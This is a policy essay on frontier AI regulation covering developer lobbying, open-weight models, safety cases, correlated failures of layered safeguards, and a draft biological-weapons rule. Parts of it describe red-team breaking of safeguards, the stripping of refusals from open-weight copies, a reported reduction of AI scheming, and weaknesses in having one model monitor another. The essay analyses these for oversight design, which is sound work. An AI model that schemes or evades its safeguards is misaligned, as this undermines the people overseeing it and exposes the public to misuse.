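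The big developers don't all want the same rules. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in September 2025, shortly before it became law. OpenAI had asked Governor Newsom that August to treat companies that signed the EU's code as complying with California's requirements. In 2026 OpenAI proposed that Congress write the California, New York and Illinois laws into federal law and then override the states, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). A single set of rules would help small firms with few lawyers. It would also stop states from adding tougher requirements, which would suit OpenAI.

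The Massachusetts proposal put Anthropic at odds with Google and OpenAI. In October 2026 a draft AI bill from Anthropic leaked and drew a backlash, as Gold (2026) reported in *Anthropic's leaked AI bill sparks backlash*. *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues, 2026) compares the proposals of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, and notes that some smaller competitors, including Cohere, have pushed back against the calls for regulation.

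Other companies have campaigned for open models. Prior (2026), in *Nvidia (NASDAQ: NVDA) And Tech Giants Push For Open-Weight AI*, reports that 25 technology companies signed a letter in July 2026 arguing that American leadership in AI depends on open models. Nvidia sells the chips that run these models, so it also has a commercial interest.

Support for a rule doesn't prove that a company wants to hold back its rivals. Anthropic had published a safety framework years before SB 53 required one, so the law probably cost it less than a competitor starting from nothing. This would be true whether Anthropic wrote the framework out of concern about AI or because it expected regulation, so its endorsement of SB 53 is weak evidence of either motive. Opposition is equally hard to interpret, since a company may object because a rule is badly designed or because it is expensive.

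A saw mandate would have made SawStop's competitors pay SawStop or leave the market. SB 53 doesn't make anyone pay Anthropic, and it exempts the start-ups that a cynical incumbent would most want to burden. But it could still put another large developer at a disadvantage if that developer had prepared less.

Regulation can also hurt the companies that ask for it. In June 2026, the Commerce Department restricted foreign access to two of Anthropic's models. Anthropic couldn't check each user's nationality in real time, so it had to switch the models off for all customers worldwide (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*).

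### Developers who publish their models

Open-weight developers lose control of a model once people download it, and money can't solve that problem. Ball accepts that these developers can't guarantee most of the safeguards expected at the frontier, and says that "the resolution to this problem is unclear." In 2025 Ball thought that the benefits of open models probably outweighed the added risk, but that this could change.

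Whether open-weight developers can comply with a rule therefore depends on its wording. They can train a model to refuse dangerous requests, test it and publish the results, but they can't guarantee that the refusals will survive a skilled user's changes. A rule that required such a guarantee would in effect ban capable open-weight models, unless filtering the training data turns out to work much better than anyone has yet shown.

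Such a ban would remove serious competitors. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured each open model's lag from the date a publicly available closed model first reached the same score on a common index. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. The lag grows every day until someone releases a better open model, and Kimi's was only 64 days when its weights came out on 4 November.

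Other measures show a longer gap between open and closed models. Epoch AI found an average gap of four months in general ability since January 2026. Barry looked only at cybersecurity in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. An earlier comparison, *How far behind are open models?*, found a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones. Open models may look better on public tests partly because developers can train on the questions. Raschka also points out that developers of closed models may have reached the same scores earlier with models they had not released.

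A gap of a few months matters little for competition. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reported in September that the best open model was three points behind the closed leader on one index, at 60% of the price. Closed developers can't raise prices far while customers have that option. If a law removed that option, the remaining companies would gain much more than they could from any of the compliance costs above.

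The gap between the best closed and open models determines how long defenders' "adaptation buffer" lasts. In October 2026 the open model GLM-5.3 scored 160 on Epoch's cybersecurity index, between OpenAI's GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162), according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had restricted in April, scored 165, so the best open model still hadn't caught up with it six months later. Mantell and Stewart caution that some scores come from only a few tests.

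Even with that delay, open models are already dangerous enough to matter. Lee (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, found that GLM-5.3 could turn published security fixes into working attacks before users received the update. A flood of serious vulnerability disclosures that same October led Lambert (2026) to ask, *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*

An American ban would be a poor response on its own. It would stop Amazon from publishing a successor to Ergo, but it wouldn't stop a Chinese company from publishing a successor to Kimi, which is about three months ahead of Ergo. Attackers would still have the most capable open model, while law-abiding American customers would lose domestic ones. A ban that many countries enforced would do more for safety, but nobody could recall the copies people already have.

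Washington has so far taken the opposite approach. Mozilla says the government debated a ban and decided against it. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) reported in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* that in August 2026 the White House decided to exempt open models from its voluntary vetting of advanced AI. According to Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), the exemption applies to American open-weight models, and the government might still review one later if its capabilities increased sharply. People familiar with the plan expected the vetting to apply to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. This policy gives the largest closed developers extra work and spares their open competitors.

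### Does a common floor help careful companies?

The best economic argument for a mandate is that it stops careless companies from undercutting careful ones. Suppose a safeguard adds 5% to a developer's costs and most customers choose the cheapest model. A company that adopts the safeguard voluntarily loses business to one that doesn't. If every company has to adopt it, none loses customers by doing so. Hashim and colleagues report that an updated bill in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, would set such a minimum standard nationwide.

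The argument is sound if the floor covers every product that customers might switch to. Exempting small firms does little damage while they have few customers. Exempting open models is riskier, because a customer annoyed by a closed model's price or refusals can download an open model that is only months behind. But a floor high enough to exclude open models would protect the large developers of closed models from this competition.

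Public money could reduce the conflict. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) presents an economic model in which overly strict regulation may force a provider to leave the market, while subsidies are a less direct way to increase spending on safety. Governments could pay for shared data on attacks, free classifiers and the training of evaluators. Small developers would gain the most, because these fixed costs are the hardest for them to bear.

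## How should an AI rule treat a safeguard that addresses one failure mode?

An AI rule should credit the safeguard for the harm it demonstrably prevents and hold the developer separately responsible for the rest. The hard part is deciding who measures how much harm the safeguard prevents. There are five main options, and a regulator can combine most of them.

### Require it as a minimum

The simplest answer is to make the safeguard compulsory and let firms add others. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, wants the government to set mandatory standards for the most capable models because voluntary promises have a poor record. According to ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, each of the three leading developers walked back or worked around its own safety commitments within two years. ARI wants adequate safeguards wherever tests reveal dangerous capabilities,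 but it doesn't ask for refusal training in particular.

The best objection to a rule that requires a specific technique is that the most effective technique keeps changing. Developers have mostly used human feedback to make models refuse harmful requests more often, but Schuett and colleagues cite research suggesting that changing how a model represents harmful behaviour internally may work better. A rule that named the older method would require every developer to keep using it, even if the newer one proved more effective.

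Supporters can reply that a minimum doesn't have to name a technique and never stops a firm from doing more. Some practices are also settled enough for a specific rule. Schuett and colleagues give the example of programmes that reward outsiders for reporting software flaws, which technology companies have run for years. The reply is sound, but a minimum would achieve little for refusal training. The leading developers already do it, so the rule would mainly affect careless ones.

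### Set a test for each hazard

For misuse, Schuett and colleagues want standard-setters to specify an objective, such as a certain level of resistance to jailbreaks, and leave the practices to developers. Yoo (2026), in *The Role of Standards in Enabling the AI Stack*, also wants standards to contain performance requirements, and describes one such standard, for automated driving, from the engineering body IEEE. It covers seven common driving situations instead of defining safe driving in general, and separates 23 attributes that an inspector can verify beforehand from six that can be demonstrated only through use on real roads.

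But firms learn to pass tests. Schuett and colleagues mention Volkswagen, whose diesel cars ran much cleaner in official emissions tests than on the road. An AI developer can get a similar result without intending to cheat, because a model trained on questions like those in the test will do better on the test than in use. Yoo lists this problem, called overfitting, among the reasons customers need to know how a developer tested its model.

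Regulators can keep their tests secret, change them often and compare the results with what happens after release. A developer can't easily challenge a result from tests it hasn't seen. But publishing every attack would help criminals as well as developers, so some secrecy seems unavoidable.

The more fundamental weakness is that someone has to think of a hazard before a rule can require a safeguard against it. Regulators probably would not have written a test for whether a model sends false murder tips to the Philadelphia police.

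### Make the developer prove its case

Regulators could instead require a full risk assessment in which each safeguard counts only toward the hazards it has been shown to reduce. Several industries do this with a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The British nuclear industry formally adopted the idea in 1965. A safety case starts with a broad claim, such as "this model will not lead to a catastrophe", and divides it into narrower claims about each dangerous event. Evidence that a model refuses dangerous requests would support only one of the narrower claims.

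*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) distinguishes two kinds of safety case for misuse. A developer can argue that its model isn't capable enough to help with the harm, or that the model is capable enough but its safeguards would prevent misuse. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) works through the second kind. It describes the attacker and the scenario, tests the safeguards, uses the results to estimate the risk, and compares that estimate with a threshold.

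Suppose a model without safeguards would contribute to one disaster every 100 years, and the threshold is one every 1,000 years. The safeguards must then remove 90% of the risk. If tests support only a 60% reduction, the estimated rate is one disaster every 250 years, and the developer must add more safeguards, restrict access or withhold the model.

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, University of York, 2026) argues that AI researchers have adopted the term "safety case" without much of the method. Most AI safety cases focus on release and argue that a model is safe because tests found nothing wrong, whereas engineers make an aircraft engine safe by reducing the dangers at every stage of its design and use tests only to confirm this. Feakins and colleagues want a safety case to begin with development and continue until the system is retired. They also object to turning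 successful arguments into fixed standards. A regulator that always accepted "refusal training plus a classifier" would be setting a design standard without intending to.

A safety case also needs someone to accept the residual risk. For example, OpenAI and Apollo Research reported that a form of deliberative alignment cut scheming, in which a model covertly pursues its own aims, from over 10% to under 1%. Under a safety case, a named person would have to decide whether the remaining scheming is tolerable. British regulators ask whether the risk is "as low as reasonably practicable", which lets a firm stop when further reductions would cost grossly more than they are worth. That test becomes very hard to apply if the harm could be human extinction.

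The main objection to safety cases is that a firm can produce a persuasive document and change nothing, which engineers call paper safety. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt has criticised safety cases on related grounds, and would prefer developers to focus on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case consists largely of collecting evidence about risk. Schuett and colleagues add that regulators find it much easier to judge a firm's practices than to prescribe them, and suggest that some regulators might work permanently in developers' offices. I expect this to help only if the regulator can, and sometimes does, reject a safety case.

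Ball and Ramakrishnan would assess the whole company, because some dangers aren't tied to any one model. In their example, a company has a powerful agent with no dangerous knowledge of biology and a weaker model that has such knowledge. Each might pass its own test, but together they could pose a serious risk. The danger also isn't tied to one model when an employee sabotages a safety system or a thief steals a valuable algorithm.

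A rule for large companies also leaves a gap, since dangerous biological abilities may spread to smaller developers. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept this but reply that the largest developers would still need special oversight, and that society should invest heavily in withstanding attacks. They admit that "we do not have any very good answer" on how to regulate everyone else.

### Approve private bodies to set the standards

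Ball proposes that the government license several private bodies to write standards and audit developers every year. Joining would be voluntary. A certified developer would get protection from lawsuits over its customers' misuse, unless it had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. The private bodies could revise a test much faster than a legislature could, and one of them might specialise in open-weight models.

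Developers would be tempted to choose the most lenient certifying body. Ball responds that if the government revokes a body's licence, every developer it certified loses protection from lawsuits, so a careful company has a reason to avoid a lax body with careless clients. But the threat may not be credible. If one body certified most of the largest developers, a government would hesitate to expose them all to lawsuits at once.

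It would also be hard to find people who understand the technology and have no financial interest in it. Ball suggests making staff sell their shares and keeping recent industry employees off the boards. ARI objects that no independent market for this work exists yet, so the government should do the checking at first and always keep the power to step in. That seems right, and the government could still hand over much of the work later.

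### Leave the choice to firms

Yoo prefers voluntary standards that can change with the technology. Many products now combine the work of several companies, and a business that builds on someone else's model has good reason to demand evidence that the model works. Yoo also argues that regulators should compare an AI system with what would happen without it, not with zero risk. For example, they should compare a driverless car with a competent human driver.

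Developers' broken promises count against this approach, but the more basic objection is that most of the harm from misuse falls on people who aren't customers. Yoo concedes that voluntary standards can lead to a race to the bottom or industry capture, but argues that government rules have the same weaknesses.

Leaving the choice of safeguards to firms is fairly reasonable for ordinary mistakes but a poor way to deal with biological weapons. A hospital that buys an inaccurate model will soon have unhappy doctors and can switch to another supplier. But it would barely notice if the model also helped a stranger make a weapon.

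### Why adding layers can mislead

Whichever answer a regulator chooses, developers will usually offer several safeguards together. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) says that layering flawed techniques can offer much stronger protection than any of them alone. How much stronger depends on whether the layers fail together:

share that gets through = share that beats the first safeguard × share of those that also beats the second

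Suppose two safeguards each stop 90% of attempts. If they fail independently, 10% of attempts beat the first and 10% of those beat the second, so 1% get through. If half of the attempts that beat the first also beat the second, 5% get through. If all of them do, 10% get through and the second safeguard adds nothing. A regulator who tested each safeguard separately could not tell these three cases apart.

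*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) gives a more extreme example. Ten layers that each fail 10% of the time would all fail together once in ten billion times if their failures were independent, but one time in ten if their failures were perfectly correlated.

Even a small weakness shared by every layer limits how much protection extra layers can add. Suppose each layer fails 10% of the time, but 1% of attempts defeat every layer at once and the other failures are independent. Two layers then let through about 1.8% of attempts, and ten layers let through just over 1%. After the first few layers, adding more barely helps until the developer fixes the shared weakness.

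Dung and Mai compared seven methods of making AI systems safe and found that the cheap, widely used ones share almost all their failure modes. They relied on reasoning rather than experiments, and they considered models that have harmful aims rather than people who misuse models. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) does describe some experimental evidence from software. In one study, Nogueira and colleagues gave twelve models 224 programming problems. The models failed the same tests far more often than they would have if their errors were independent. A majority vote among five of them produced less than half the improvement that independent errors would have allowed. The paper also describes research that found that errors become more alike as models improve, which is worrying for any developer that uses one model to monitor another.

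Even researchers who study safety can overlook this problem. Feakins and colleagues sketch how a developer might reduce the risk from chemical, biological and nuclear weapons by first training the model with human feedback, then adding deliberative alignment to deal with the harmful requests that still succeed. Both steps teach the same model to refuse, so a trick that gets past one may well get past the other. Stealing the model would defeat both, along with any classifier that runs on the developer's computers.

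A weaker safeguard can therefore be the better addition. If 10% of attempts get past the first safeguard, a second that stops only 70% of attempts but fails for unrelated reasons would cut that to 3%, compared with 5% for a 90% safeguard that shares half of the first one's failures. A developer can test how much the failures overlap by collecting the attacks that beat the first safeguard and trying them on the second.

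### Old rules and neglected hazards

A rule can also stay in force after the facts behind it have changed. For example, the computing thresholds in many AI laws and proposals depend on a link between training compute and danger. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that this link was weakened by OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, which improves when it has more time to think about a question. An outdated safety requirement can be even harder to remove than a threshold, because firms that have already paid to comply have little reason to help newcomers avoid the cost.

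The requirement also affects what people focus on. Suppose a safety team can spend the next month either raising its refusal score from 98% to 99% or making the model harder to steal. If the regulator publishes only the refusal score, the team's managers will probably choose to raise it, even if theft is the bigger danger. The regulator's few experts will probably concentrate on the score too, because it is the easiest thing for them to check.

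Some rules discourage developers from looking for hazards. Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that if a law applies only to models with known dangerous properties, a developer can avoid the law by not investigating. A better rule would apply whether or not the developer has investigated, and would require it to report, alongside any score, the largest risk that its safeguards don't address.

### A draft rule on biological weapons

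Suppose a legislator proposes this rule:

> A developer must train its models to refuse requests for help with biological weapons.

Seven questions, taken in order, would improve it. The numbers in the revised wording are starting points for argument.

How much harm a rule covers depends on how it defines the failure mode. Someone who wants help with a weapon might ask an AI model openly, trick it, split the project into harmless-looking questions, or use a stolen or altered copy. How the expected harm divides among these routes is largely guesswork, but suppose open requests account for 20%, tricks and split-up projects for 50%, and stolen or altered copies for 30%. A rule about refusing requests that mention weapons covers little more than the 20% from open requests. A rule about the help people receive also covers tricks and split-up projects, for a total of 70%. Similarly, a saw brake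 covers more accidents when the failure mode is defined as "the hand meets the blade" than when it is defined more narrowly.

The rule also needs a baseline, because a model that repeats a school textbook adds no danger. It can use Yoo's baseline, which is the world as it is.

> A developer must prevent its models from giving serious help towards a biological weapon, even if the request looks innocent. Help is serious if it makes success much more likely than it would be with only published books and a search engine. The developer must also tell the regulator what other ways its models could contribute to such a weapon and what it is doing about each.

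A rule should take into account how well the safeguard performs in tests, because no developer can promise to prevent the failure entirely. The UK AI Security Institute has broken the safeguards of every system it has tested, and Yoo notes that even a system that is right 99.999% of the time makes one mistake in every 100,000 answers.

A fixed list of questions is a weak measure of a safeguard. If a model refuses all of 300 randomly chosen attempts, we can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of such attempts would succeed, but attackers don't choose at random and keep looking until they find one that works. A better measure is how many hours of expert effort it takes to break the safeguard, which was just over seven for the strongest system in the institute's 2025 report.

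> An independent expert team must attack the complete product for ten hours, using methods the developer has not seen, and the product must not give them serious help. The developer must then estimate the remaining risk. It may credit a second safeguard only with stopping attacks that got past the first.

Ten hours won't stop a group that is willing to spend months, which is why the rule still needs the estimate of remaining risk.

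An AI rule doesn't need the kind of licensing clause that the table-saw proposal lacked, because developers have published the main methods of refusal training and several classifiers are free. The rule shouldn't name a technique, since that could create a monopoly. It should also let a developer pass by showing that its model lacks the knowledge to help a user cause the harm in question. Evaluators are scarcer than safeguards, so ARI's suggestion that the government start doing evaluations itself is useful.

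> The developer may use any method, including keeping dangerous material out of the training data. The regulator will run the test itself until at least three independent evaluators can do so.

Users of an open-weight model can remove safeguards such as refusals, often with very little computing power, so testing the version on the developer's website would reveal almost nothing about how altered copies behave. Testing an altered copy is fairer to the public, but requiring it to pass could amount to a ban on capable open models.

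If people can already download a model that gives the same help, publishing another one adds little danger. The drawback of this reasoning is that each release makes the next one easier to justify, but banning the second model wouldn't make the first one unavailable.

If users can download or retrain the model, the expert team may spend up to $10,000 altering it before the test. The baseline for serious help includes models that anyone can already download. A developer that does not publish its model must protect it from theft.

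**How does it affect legitimate users?** An average refusal rate can hide a large effect on a small group. Anthropic's early classifiers increased refusals by 0.38 percentage points across ordinary use. If 2% of conversations were about biology and all the extra refusals fell on them, the classifiers would have blocked 19% of biology conversations. The rule should therefore require measuring refusals among the people most likely to face them.

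> The product must give useful answers to at least 97% of a changing set of ordinary questions from doctors, biology students and vaccine researchers. The developer must let researchers apply for fuller access once it has verified their identity and work.

Ball would protect a certified developer from lawsuits over misuse, while ARI would give it no protection. Ball also mentions compromises, such as limiting protection to incidents that cause less than $500 million in damage, or presuming that the developer took reasonable care until someone proves otherwise. The $500 million limit would leave developers open to lawsuits over the worst biological weapons disasters.

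An AI rule should treat a passed test as evidence only about the failure mode that the test measured, as Judge Byron did with the saw guard standard.

> Passing the test is evidence that the developer took reasonable care against people who try to trick the product into giving serious help. It is not a defence to claims about theft, the actions of AI agents or any other danger. The developer may not advertise a pass as proof that its model is safe.

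New attacks keep appearing, so the test must be repeated, and the regulator must be able to change the ten-hour figure without new legislation. An expiry date would force a review, but it would also let opponents end the rule by delaying its renewal. Keeping the old figure in force until the regulator replaces it is safer.

The regulator must repeat the test every six months, and within two weeks of learning of a new attack that works. Each year it must publish a new figure for the hours of attack or explain why the old one should stay. It must also report whether the rule still prevents enough harm to justify its cost.

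The last report could recommend repealing the rule. If anyone could download a model that gives expert help with biological weapons, other models' refusals would inconvenience biologists and protect hardly anyone. Governments would then do more good by spending the money on detecting and treating outbreaks.
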